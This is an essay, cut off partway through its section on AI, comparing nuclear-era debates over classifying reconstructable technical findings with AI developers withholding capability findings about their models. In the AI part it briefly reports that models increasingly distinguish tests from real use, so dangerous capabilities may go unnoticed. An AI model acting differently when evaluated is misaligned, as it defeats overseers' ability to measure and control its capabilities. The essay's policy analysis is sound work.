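# Does withholding technical findings from outside experts keep them secret?

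## What sort of secret a technical finding is

A technical finding is a result about how nature or a device behaves, such as a physical constant or a weakness in a cipher. Governments, laboratories and companies often withhold such findings from outsiders, usually because they fear that an enemy or a competitor will use them. Unlike a battle plan, a technical finding is something other competent people may be able to work out on their own, and scientists and officials have argued since the 1940s over whether hiding one achieves much. Some think it is futile, some think it gains useful time, and some think it mostly delays people it was not meant to delay. The same argument now applies to artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most capable models learn things about them that outside researchers do not know.

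On 15 February 1946, while Congress was drafting a law on nuclear research, the American physicist Louis Ridenour explained to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy the difference between a secret that only its holder can reveal and a fact that others can discover. Ridenour had spent the war working on radar as assistant director of the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. If he thought of a number and kept it to himself, he told the senators, they could not learn it unless he chose to tell them. But if he knew the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount of that form of uranium that a bomb needs for its chain reaction, and kept that to himself, they would only have to find it out without his help. They might be annoyed with him, he said, but his silence "cannot keep you in ignorance".

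That last remark depends on a condition that Ridenour didn't state. Arvin Quist states it in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of his manual for officials who classify documents. Using a similar example, he writes that competent scientists can discover how many neutrons a uranium-235 nucleus releases when it splits, provided they have the proper materials and equipment. In practice, a well-equipped state laboratory meets that condition, but almost nobody else does.

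### Objective and subjective secrets

Classifiers have since named the two kinds of secret that Ridenour's examples illustrate. A subjective secret is a hidden choice, such as the date of an invasion, which outsiders can learn only by theft, leak or disclosure. An objective secret is a hidden fact that others can discover by their own work. Reconstruction is discovering it that way, without a theft or leak. Quist lists five properties of each kind, and the historian of science Peter Galison restates them in nearly the same terms in *Removing Knowledge* (2004).

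| | Subjective secret (an invasion date) | Objective secret (neutrons per fission) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Compact: a few words convey it | Diffuse: it usually takes long reports |
| Who understands it | Almost anyone, so anyone can steal it | Usually only other specialists |
| Can outsiders work it out? | No, because it is arbitrary | Yes, if they ask the right question |
| Can the owner change it? | Yes, until nearly the last moment | No, a fact of nature has one value |
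| Life as a secret | Short: the event itself reveals it | Possibly long, if discovery takes much effort |

These are tendencies more than tests. Ridenour's own example, a critical mass, is an exception to one of them because it is a single figure that a spy could memorise. It is still an objective secret because someone else can measure it.

The secret in the bottom row of the table may last the longest, even though nobody can keep it forever. The owner of an invasion date knows in advance when that secret will expire. A physical constant stays secret until another laboratory works it out, and the original holder may not learn that this has happened. A general who suspects a leak can also move the landing to another beach, but the holder of a physical constant has no such remedy, because nobody can change how many neutrons a nucleus releases.

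Engineering designs fit the scheme less neatly. Ridenour treated them as a separate type in a 1945 article, and Quist explains why one might. A design is a way of using a fact of nature, several designs may use the same fact, and engineers can always improve on them. Quist nevertheless counts designs as objective secrets, because they too are diffuse, hard for a layman to follow and open to rediscovery. (Ridenour's remedy for scientific findings was "security by achievement", meaning that a country should stay ahead by working faster.) A rival trying to reconstruct a withheld technique therefore needs only to find one that works, which may differ from the original.

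American trade secret law makes a similar distinction. It covers a manufacturing process or the formula for Coca-Cola, which a competitor might discover independently, but not the date a company plans to release a new product. Quist suggests that companies hardly need legal help with dates, since few people have to know them and they only have to stay secret for a short while. A production process has to stay secret for years, and many employees come to know it.

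### What AI developers know and outsiders do not

AI companies hold both sorts of secret. An AI model is a computer program that has mostly learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest current capability. The release date of a frontier developer's next model is a subjective secret, while what the model can do looks more like an objective one.

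A capability finding is a result about what a model can do. It differs from knowledge of how the company built the model, and from the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a public example. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

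As its wording ("could not rule out") shows, that finding is very different from a physical constant. Bengio and colleagues define a capability as what a system can do, and how competently, under specific conditions, so a different test may give a different answer. They also report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A developer may therefore be withholding a finding that is wrong. A measured constant can also be wrong, but it is easier to define how to repeat the measurement.

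A developer does much of its learning during internal deployment, the company's own use of a model before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers are increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. Outsiders can't test a model while it stays inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), customers need stable versions of a product, but a company can keep retraining and splitting an internal model with no natural stopping point. A finding about such a model can therefore go out of date, unlike the size of a critical mass, which is fixed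 by physics.

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Of these, only capabilities are clearly objective secrets. A company chooses how to use its model and who inside must approve that use, and an outsider cannot discover those choices by experiment. Mitigations are only partly objective secrets, because an outsider might test how well a type of safeguard works on another model and still not know whether the company has switched it on.

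The law has begun to cover what AI companies do internally. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) includes in its definition of catastrophic risk the risks from a developer's storage or use of a model, as well as from its deployment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, large frontier developers must publish a yearly account of how they manage such risks, including those from internal use. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

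### Four things a holder can withhold

The phrases "keeping the bomb secret" and "keeping a model secret" each cover four different secrets: the fact that something is possible, the measured result, the method, and the object itself. A holder can keep any of these secret while revealing the others.

The most basic technical secret is that something can be done at all. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes physicists who realised in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was feasible and tried that spring to restrict the knowledge. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, thought that the possibility of the atomic bomb was the one secret about it that might have been kept, and that the United States had revealed it to every potential enemy. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "some fifty per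 cent of his way" to finding it, though he offered no measurement to support the figure. Evidence that something can be done is a feasibility signal, and it helps others even without the method. An AI company would be withholding such a signal if its unreleased model could find serious flaws in software that experts had already searched thoroughly, and the company let nobody know that any model could do this.

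The next kind of finding is a measurement of how much, how often or how likely, such as Ridenour's critical mass. Galison describes American rules that, in 1950, allowed a physicist to state that a neutron striking certain uranium or plutonium nuclei could release a gamma ray, but not how likely this was. The AI equivalent is a test score, such as the share of attempts at a task in which a model succeeds. A company can announce that its model is good at biology without publishing the score. Another reason to keep a number secret is that outsiders can sometimes infer other facts from it. The United States kept even the price of highly enriched uranium secret until 1955, and Galison presumes this was because the price offered clues to how the government made it.

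The method is the way of getting the result. For an AI model, it is the training recipe, including the choice of data and the techniques that a company applies after the initial training. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania wrote a book on the physics of the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946. They had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and they worked from published sources. Their book included the idea of implosion, which was one of the project's two approaches and was still classified. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, insisted that they remove the section. The official who dealt with the physicists told them that the War Department would prefer potential enemies to work the idea out for themselves, and did not claim that they would be unable to. Groves had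 told a House committee in October 1945 that other nations could solve the project's practical problems if they devoted enough money, labour and time to them. He thought they would not quickly acquire the skill of American workers and managers.

The last category is the object itself. A state cannot stop others from getting enriched uranium by keeping quiet, and Quist notes that it needs other measures, such as export controls. For an AI model, the object is the set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights and has the computers to run them has the model. Some developers deliberately let anyone download the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", but may still keep the training data and method private.

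### When withholding counts as effective

The US Defense Department's handbook for classifiers, which Galison describes, contains the beginnings of a test. The classifier has to establish what foreign countries already know, and then identify how secrecy will add to the "net national advantage", for instance by guarding surprise or lead time (how much later a rival obtains a finding because somebody withheld it). Because the advantage must be "net", the classifier also has to count the disadvantages of secrecy. A claim that withholding was effective can be checked once it specifies who was late, by how long, and what harm the delay did and to whom.

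Secrecy can harm the side that keeps it. Wiener recalled that during the war the same type of integral equation arose in three American military projects with different levels of secrecy. None of the three could learn what the others had done, so the solution had, in effect, to be discovered three times. Wiener put the loss at six months to a year or more, and doubted that an enemy could easily have done as much harm with the result. This is one participant's recollection, and he had no figure for the harm an enemy could have done. Still, it includes what a claim about the harm of secrecy needs, which is a named group, a length of time and a comparison.

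The word "outsiders" is too broad for such a claim because it covers at least four groups. Capable rivals have the skill and equipment to reconstruct the finding, as Soviet physicists did in 1946. Opportunists would misuse the finding but could not produce it themselves, like the novices in the biological weapons tests. Defenders would use it to protect people, for example by repairing a software flaw before anyone attacks through it. Independent checkers would examine whether the finding is correct, or whether its holder's assurances about safety follow from it. A rule that excludes everyone without permission helps by delaying opportunists but does harm by delaying defenders and checkers.

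Officials cannot always easily tell which group they are facing. The Pennsylvania authors had a rival's skills and wanted to make a point about scientific freedom, but Wellerstein recounts that the official who met them accused them of having seen secret reports. A naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb suspected them of trying to draw hints from former project scientists, and called this an "unfair form of spying".

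An outside safety researcher, someone who studies the risks of AI models but does not work for their developer, is usually a checker and sometimes a defender. When a frontier developer withholds a capability finding, its rivals may be able to train a comparable model and measure the same thing. The researcher generally has no such model and no way to build one. The questions are therefore whom the withholding delays, for how long and to whose detriment, and whether the researcher could discover the finding independently, like the critical mass of uranium-235, or could learn it only by being told, like the number in Ridenour's head.

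## The view that findings experts can reconstruct are not worth hiding

Some of the firmest statements of this view come from people whose job was to keep nuclear secrets. Quist recounts in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that the Manhattan Project appointed four scientists in July 1946 to help decide which of its papers it could release. These Senior Responsible Reviewers first met that August and told General Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to keep them secret even for a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

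One argument against hiding a finding is that it fails because other people find the same facts. A separate argument is that hiding does harm even while it works. A person can accept either without the other, but the case against hiding is strongest when both are true, because hiding then does harm and keeps the finding secret only briefly.

The reviewers offered no measurements, but their own field provides an example. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist notes that within a few weeks in the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries independently found roughly how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. He argues that discoveries cluster like this when laboratories in several countries have reached the same frontier.

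### The Smyth Report rules

Groves's advisers had already turned the idea into a rule. The American government published the Smyth Report, its general account of the bomb project, on 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima. The physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the report, and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, drew up three categories for deciding what could go into it. According to Quist, an item had to meet at least one of the two requirements in each category.

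| Category | Requirement A | Requirement B |
|---|---|---|
| I | It is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole | It is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| II | Competent scientists generally know it already | They can deduce or guess it from what is known, together with the knowledge that the project succeeded |
| III | It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs | Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

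Category I requires whoever wants to publish an item to justify including it. Smyth could not include an item just because a rival could easily reconstruct it. The item also had to help somebody understand the project or do science.

Category II allows for inference as well as existing knowledge. The rules appear in a letter that Groves sent Smyth in May 1945, before anyone had exploded a bomb, so the project's leaders already expected that success would itself tell foreign scientists a good deal. (Groves told Congress that October that the big secret had been that the bomb would go off.)

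Under requirement B of category III, the people doing the reconstruction are a small academic group with no factory and at most 15 person-years of labor. A government could devote many times that much labor to the work, so a state that wanted a finding could easily obtain it if such a group could do so in a year.

To see how the rules fit together, suppose that the project's metallurgists had measured how much a certain alloy swells when neutrons strike it, and that the plutonium factory relied on the alloy. The result would interest American engineers, so it passes category I. Category II applies differently to the fact of swelling and the exact figure, because an outside metallurgist might guess that the alloy swells but could not deduce by how much. The finding plainly bears on bomb production, so it can pass category III only if the 15 scientists could measure it. Suppose they could,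 with a college's particle accelerator and eight months of work.

On Quist's account of the rules, Smyth could then publish the fact that the alloy swells but not the figure, which fails category II. But the text that Quist reproduces has "or" between categories II and III, which, read literally, would let Smyth publish both. The difference matters for the view that findings experts can reconstruct are not worth hiding. If an item must pass all three categories, passing the test of 15 scientists is never enough to release it, because a finding that takes new experiments to discover will usually have failed category II. The test would matter mainly for things that outsiders could guess but could not confirm without a factory.

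If the measurement required a reactor to supply enough neutrons, the figure would stay secret under either interpretation, although a state with a reactor might obtain it quickly.

*Secret science* (Manley, 1950) describes real disputes of this kind. John Manley had been one of the four reviewers, responsible for weapons. He asked whether the project should withhold its own value for a nuclear constant, accurate to two per cent, if scientists had known it to within ten per cent before the war. He also asked whether the project's name on a number made it more useful to a rival by marking it as officially accepted. He thought reviewers too easily spent time on such questions, often without result.

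A larger weakness of the rules is that they judge findings one at a time. A hundred findings that would each take 15 people a year to reconstruct would together take 1,500 working years, even though each passes the college laboratory test. Manley reports a related worry, that gathering scattered information into one volume does more damage than releasing it piece by piece. He replied that a reasonably active competitor would be willing to gather it. That is a good answer for information already in print, but a competitor who still has to do the experiments faces a much larger job.

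People who knew the project disagreed about how much the Smyth Report gave away. James Chadwick, who led the project's British scientists, estimated that the report would save a foreign government no more than three months. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project, called it a serious breach of security. Quist thinks it was probably the most valuable release of American nuclear information ever for countries seeking a weapon. Chadwick and Quist could both be right, because a report that saved three months for a government with good physicists might save much more time for one without them.

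Chadwick had another reason for accepting publication. He thought it might be necessary to protect the project's essential facts. Reporters, politicians and the project's own staff would all want to talk once the bomb was public, and a published account set limits on what they could disclose.

### The Tolman Committee and security by achievement

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on what else to release. Its seven members, all scientists, included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run weapon development, and they delivered their first report in about two weeks. Quist lists the eight grounds for release that they adopted. Six concern progress in general science and technology and in the military and nonmilitary sides of nuclear science and technology. The other two cover information "already substantially known" outside the project and information that anyone could readily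 obtain "by theory or minor experimentation". The committee's three grounds for withholding information were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to patents.

Minor experimentation is a stricter standard than the Smyth rules' year of work by 15 people. The committee gave no formula for weighing the grounds, and expected their importance to change with the state of knowledge and with international affairs.

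The committee's members did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security in the long term. They thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. Their lists were a compromise. Manley's summary puts medical research and the chemistry of fission products among the subjects for immediate release, while the nuclear characteristics of certain critical isotopes had to wait on international events. The committee was therefore still holding back facts of nature, including some of those most useful for a bomb.

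The alternative to concealment was "security by achievement", or staying ahead by working faster, which Quist calls a recurrent theme among scientific and technical leaders since the war. Secrecy can delay the holder's own work as well as a rival's, so the holder's lead grows only by the difference between the two delays, and it shrinks if the holder is delayed more. If Chadwick's estimate was right, suppressing the Smyth Report would have gained at most three months over a foreign government, and any delay to American research would have reduced that gain.

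Quist quotes a 1946 report on American wartime science, which concluded that secrecy had done more harm than good for some techniques. Enemy scientists often found them independently, so secrecy "merely slowed down our own production". The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon, credited American leads in microwave electronics and computers to the openness that followed the government's 1946 decision to release its wartime research. This is suggestive, but both fields had other advantages, such as large markets, and we can't know how they would have developed if the research had stayed secret.

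Openness also works less well when only one side practises it. After a conference in Geneva in 1955, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything Americans knew and shared nothing in return. By 1974 the AEC had gone further. One of its policy statements on declassification, as Quist paraphrases it, ranked slowing hostile nations above advancing American progress.

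That ranking makes sense for a weapon that is dangerous in anyone's hands. Staying ahead protects a country when the better radar or the faster aircraft wins, but it protects less against a rival with a few crude atomic bombs, which can do terrible damage even when it is many years behind.

Cryptographers solved a similar problem by changing what had to be secret. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay safe even when the enemy knows its design. Only the key, a short, changeable setting shared by a particular sender and receiver, should need protecting. The design is an objective secret, which an enemy can work out from a captured machine or enough intercepted messages, while the key is a subjective secret, which its owner can replace the same day. An agency that follows Kerckhoffs's principle may still keep the design secret, as long as the cipher's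 security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if everything except the key is public, works because people design ciphers and can redesign them. A critical mass is a physical fact, so nobody can redesign it to depend on a secret key. Someone who holds such a fact and concludes that it will come out can at best protect something else, such as the supply of uranium.

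### How officials made the idea routine

By the time Quist wrote his manual, classifiers routinely considered whether outside experts could reconstruct a finding when deciding whether to classify it. In the chapter *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, he gives classifiers three questions and breaks them into twelve criteria.

| Question | What the classifier checks |
|---|---|
| Does the government have the power to control the information? | (1) what is already published; (2) whether anyone can see it from a public place; (3) whether ownership, contract or statute gives control; (4) whether other nations that know it will also control it |
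| Do adversaries already know it? | (1) again; (5) unpublished but unclassified knowledge at home and abroad; (6) how much of the American part foreigners know; (7) classified knowledge at home and abroad; (8) what commercial products reveal; (9) what unauthorised disclosures have revealed |
| Can adversaries readily obtain it? | (10) simple calculation or minor experiment; (11) reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to learn how it works |
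| For an innovation | (12) whether others will shortly make the same discovery |

Quist argues that classifying a finding is usually not worthwhile if an adversary can easily obtain it through its own research, because the benefit of slightly delaying the adversary may be smaller than the harm of delaying work at home. He extends this to some findings that are more than routine advances, since certain innovations become almost inevitable as knowledge builds up and several nations work on the same problem.

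Criterion 7 is the hardest to apply because an adversary that has reconstructed an important finding will probably classify it too. The holder's own experts then won't hear about it, so the classifier has to rely on intelligence agencies to find out.

The most quoted figure for how long secrets last comes from the Defense Science Board's task force on secrecy. Frederick Seitz, who had warned about one-sided openness, chaired it, and Edward Teller was a member. The task force wrote in its summary that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that it was more reasonable to assume others would learn it in as little as one. It thought the Pentagon would benefit from cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 per cent. It held that most research should be open and that secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed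 drawings and special manufacturing techniques.

These numbers are less certain than they look. In the body of the report, the task force wrote that "one may guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, which implies that some of it stays secret longer. The advice about one year was a warning not to rely on secrecy for vital information beyond that. The estimate is an experienced panel's guess about how long secrets survive independent discovery, espionage and "other means" combined, with no separate figure for reconstruction.

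Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, rejected the idea that no secret can be kept very long. He told newspaper editors in 1948 that it "flies in the face of the facts", in a passage that Quist reproduces in *Security Classification of Information*. His example was a method of detecting submarines, which the United States had spent years developing and had kept secret to its great benefit in the war. Yet in 1945 Bush had argued that the country's defence depended on scientific advances, which would come faster if knowledge spread. He therefore rejected a strong version of the reviewers' first claim but accepted their second, at least in general.

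Current American law gives a limited role to the argument that hiding such findings is futile. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs Restricted Data (RD), the legal category for information on nuclear weapons and the materials for them. The text in force in August 2026 requires the Energy Department's director of classification to weigh seven criteria. The first is whether the information is so widely known, or so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", that classifying it would make people doubt the classification programme's credibility. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) has almost the same words, so the department kept the test when it revised the rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

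The obviousness of a finding counts in favor of release because hiding it looks foolish, but the director still weighs this against other considerations, such as whether release would help terrorists. Officials presume that basic science is unclassified. They presume the opposite about the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, when those properties are useful mainly for weapons. Both are facts of nature, but officials treat them differently because of how they can be used. If significant doubt remains about the need to classify something, the director is not allowed to classify it.

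The same regulation lets the department classify information that private people have generated without a government contract, if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy makes that decision in writing. The department may therefore classify an American's reconstruction of a nuclear secret. That power can't stop a foreign laboratory, but it shows that officials still see reason to protect a finding after someone outside has reached it.

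### The ground that the Tolman Committee rejected

The Tolman Committee decided in 1945 that "cannot be kept secret" was not a proper ground for releasing information. Quist reports the decision without giving a reason.

This view has much in its favor, because a reviewer can look up whether a finding is in print and ask an expert whether a short experiment would produce it. To conclude that a finding cannot be kept secret, the reviewer has to forecast what foreign laboratories, spies and careless colleagues will do. That criterion also doesn't specify how soon the finding must be likely to come out. If every fact of nature comes out eventually, the criterion, read literally, already applies to all of them, including those the committee thought worth guarding if war was near.

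This view also treats secrets that might be stolen like findings that experts could reconstruct. The number of bombs in the stockpile might leak, but a rival couldn't calculate it from physics, and the sensible response to a likely leak is to guard the figure better. Secrecy can keep some value even after a leak. Quist describes an Energy Department policy of neither confirming nor denying what outsiders publish on classified subjects, because a comment could lend credibility to a guess.

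However, the committee's remaining grounds cover what outsiders already know and what they could get with little effort, but not a finding that requires a large effort a rival is already making. If a foreign state has built the laboratory and hired the staff, it will get the result, and continuing to guard that result slows research at home. Guarding it also weakens the protection of other secrets, if the Defense Science Board was right that officials could enforce the rules more rigorously if there were far fewer secrets.

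The committee was probably right to reject the ground as worded, because it depends on whether a secret will get out but sets no time by which that must happen. A usable version would set one, for example by applying only when a rival will have the finding within a year whatever the holder does. The 1970 task force came close to this when it proposed that every classified document carry a time limit, generally one to five years, which officials could extend only on clear evidence that circumstances had changed.

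## The view that secrecy buys time

Someone can think a finding is worth hiding even if they expect rivals to reconstruct it eventually. If a country keeps a weapon secret until it has won the war, it loses little when foreign engineers work out the design two years later. If a government learns of a new method of attack a year before its enemies do, it can spend that year building a defence.

Hanson Baldwin, an American military journalist whom Quist quotes, thought that nobody could keep military secrets for long, but added that there is nearly always "a definite time limit on their importance". On that view, secrecy only needs to last as long as the secret matters. Vannevar Bush's submarine-detection method fits this view because the United States mainly needed to hide it until the war ended. The example shows that a wartime secret can hold, but to judge how much the secrecy helped, we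 would need to know whether enemy crews could have evaded the method if they had understood it.

The argument is weaker when the danger lasts indefinitely. A crude atomic bomb will be as destructive in ten years as it is today, so delaying a rival's bomb helps only if somebody uses the delay, for instance to negotiate controls on uranium.

### How a lead ends

Quist measures lead time from a baseline, which is how long the information would normally take to reach an adversary if nobody classified it. Four events can end the lead:

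- the adversary discovers the information independently
- somebody discloses it by accident
- somebody discloses it on purpose, as a spy or a leaker
- the government releases it

Secrecy delays outsiders only until they first obtain the finding, whether through their own work or through spying. Suppose a laboratory measures a constant in 1950. Foreign scientists would have read about it in 1951 if the laboratory had published, and they would need until 1955 to measure it themselves. If a spy gets it for them in 1953, secrecy has delayed them by two years. Catching the spy would have added two more, but even perfect security could not have delayed them past 1955.

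Independent discovery therefore limits how long secrecy can work, and the holder seldom knows when that limit will be reached. Quist writes that it is very difficult to estimate when an adversary will reach a scientific result independently, so officials usually don't set a date in advance for declassifying one. This is a practical problem for the view that secrecy buys time, because an official who can't tell when a rival has caught up will keep accepting the drawbacks of secrecy after its benefits have ended.

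A lead also depends on how fast its holder moves. According to *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, in 1971 the Defense Department adopted, or at least seriously considered, a policy of not classifying research in fields where the United States led the world and needed to keep its lead. Officials had the same aim as people who want secrecy to gain time, but they expected openness to achieve it by attracting more interest and speeding up the work.

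### How the risk of a leak grows

Two of the four events are leaks, and Quist tried to work out how likely they are. In an appendix to his manual, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, he multiplies seven factors:

P = k × NP × NCOM × CREV × COP × UAR × RTA

P is the probability that a secret reaches an adversary by a particular route within a given year. The table applies the formula to one route, in which people on a secret project accidentally include secret information in documents they write for outsiders.

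| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Chance that a writer carelessly includes the secret in a document | 1 in 10,000 |
| NP | Number of people who know the secret | 100 |
| NCOM | Documents each of them writes in a year | 10 |
| CREV | Chance that a reviewer misses the mistake | 1 in 100 |
| COP | Copies of each document | 50 |
| UAR | Chance that a copy reaches an unauthorised person | 1 (the readers are outsiders) |
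| RTA | Chance that this person passes the secret to an adversary | 1 in 1,000 |

The numbers of people, documents and copies are invented, and the other values are Quist's rough estimates or fall within his ranges. Multiplying them gives a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. If 1,000 people know the secret, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. If only 100 people know it but nobody reviews the documents, the risk is 1 in 200.

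For spies the calculation is simpler, because a spy needs to send only one message and doesn't submit it for review. From publicly reported cases, Quist guesses that about 1 in 100,000 people with a security clearance will deliberately pass secrets to a foreign government. The risk is then 1 in 10,000 if ten people know the secret and 1 in 100 if 1,000 do. (The formula works as a probability only while the answer is small. With 200,000 people it would give 2.)

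The risk from overheard conversations grows faster, because colleagues talk in pairs and a group of NP people contains NP × (NP − 1) / 2 pairs. A group of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500, so ten times as many people have about a hundred times as many chances to be overheard. Splitting the 1,000 into ten isolated groups of 100 cuts the total to 49,500 pairs. Quist concedes that nobody on a large project meets everyone else, and suggests capping NP at around 100 for this purpose. He still suspects that careless talk between colleagues is a major source of leaks.

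He warns that his constants may be wrong by a factor of ten and that the formula is too uncertain to set declassification dates. The formula also treats every cleared person as equally likely to be a spy, whatever the secret is worth. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had several thousand staff, which at 1 in 100,000 implies a chance of a few percent that any of them was a spy. At least one was, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. An adversary will try harder to recruit people who know something valuable, though a single case can't refute an average.

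The formula supports telling as few people as possible, but doing so can slow the holder's own work, as it did when Wiener's three wartime projects each had to solve the same equation. Limiting who knows a finding also does nothing to prevent outsiders from reconstructing it.

### Why reconstruction can be slow

Outsiders may take years to think of the right question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *Information Hazards* (2011), where he defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. He distinguishes detailed data, such as a blueprint, from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. He also describes an "attention hazard", in which pointing to an idea increases the risk even though the idea is already public.

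Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the most effective. Anyone who points to a few especially effective ones shortens the search. If a government talks mainly about defending against viruses, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. On this argument, silence can gain time even when every fact is already public.

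But Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Silence works best when the holder has been silent from the start and nobody notices the silence. Bostrom also says that he is cataloguing possible harms, without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of sharing information. His paper therefore gives reasons to consider secrecy in a particular case, but doesn't establish a general presumption in favour of it.

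Bostrom also challenges the idea of security by achievement. A country that is already far ahead might gain little by going faster, because its discoveries may leak faster as the gap widens. Suppose leaks limit its lead to about one generation of weapons. Inventing new generations faster would then leave the gap unchanged and give both countries more destructive weapons sooner. If weapons eventually reach a point where nobody can improve them much, going faster would also end the leader's advantage sooner. Bostrom suggests that a leader in this position might want to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead. But if leaks do speed up as the gap widens, a large lead is harder to protect through secrecy than a small one.

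The Energy Department's refusal to confirm or deny outsiders' guesses can also gain time. Under the executive order in force when Quist was writing, unauthorised publication did not automatically declassify information. A rival who reads a correct guess in a magazine must therefore test it or risk relying on it. That could give the holder some time if the test is expensive, but Quist admits that the main benefits of classification may already be gone by then. The department must also refuse consistently, because denying wrong guesses while staying silent about correct ones would effectively confirm the correct ones.

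General Groves was more specific about what would slow a rival down when he testified to Congress in October 1945. He divided the secrets of the bomb into three classes. The first was established scientific facts, which he said were not secret. The second was the solutions to practical problems, such as purifying metals, where he thought it was "merely a case of relative speed". The third and largest was the skill of American workers and managers.

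Classification can delay a rival only by hiding the second class, because the first is already public and the third is mostly not written down. Groves's testimony is therefore good evidence that a rival would need a long time, but weaker evidence that secrecy would be the reason.

### Tacit knowledge

Sociologists call most of what Groves put in his third class tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and that written descriptions do not convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They conclude that if one generation of designers stopped work without training another, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, and redeveloping them would take much more than copying.

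The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that physicists on the Manhattan Project first expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be hard and turning it into a bomb to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the work there would be too simple. The engineering was harder than the physicists had expected, which is largely why the laboratory needed several thousand staff.

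The Soviet Union received Fuchs's description of the bomb in June 1945 and set out to copy it. It had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with the help of scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos. The British effort also took longer than the Manhattan Project, and it produced a noticeably different design.

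*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes a failure within the United States. In 1952 the country founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Livermore designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques, which might have failed at Los Alamos too.

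Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. The delay gives other governments time to notice and respond. He also points out that it shrinks as techniques mature. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician who had the knack of making it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Unlike the first bomb-makers, later ones also know from the start that a bomb is possible.

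This evidence supports the claim that rivals need time, but it weakens the case for hiding documents. If the Soviet Union needed four years even with a description of the bomb, the description was not the main thing it lacked. It spent some of those years building a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, and secrecy about the design would not have affected that.

How much time withholding a design gains depends on whether a rival can do its other work while reconstructing the design. Suppose a rival needs four years to build its factories and train its staff, and two years to reconstruct the design. If it can do both at once, withholding the design gains nothing. If the staff can't start practising until they have the design, withholding it gains two years. We don't know how long the Soviet Union would have taken without Fuchs, so we can't use the four years it did take to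 judge which case is closer to the truth.

Tacit knowledge is a reason for a holder to pay more attention to people. Dennis describes how Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate when he wanted to build a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. He did so even though the Berkeley group had published many papers about theirs. A rival that hires an experienced engineer may gain more than one that steals a report.

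### The argument applied to AI

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought the argument into public debate about AI. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model's capabilities and gave its scores on many examinations, including a simulated bar exam on which it placed in about the top 10 per cent of test takers. But the report withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used in training, how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the training method.

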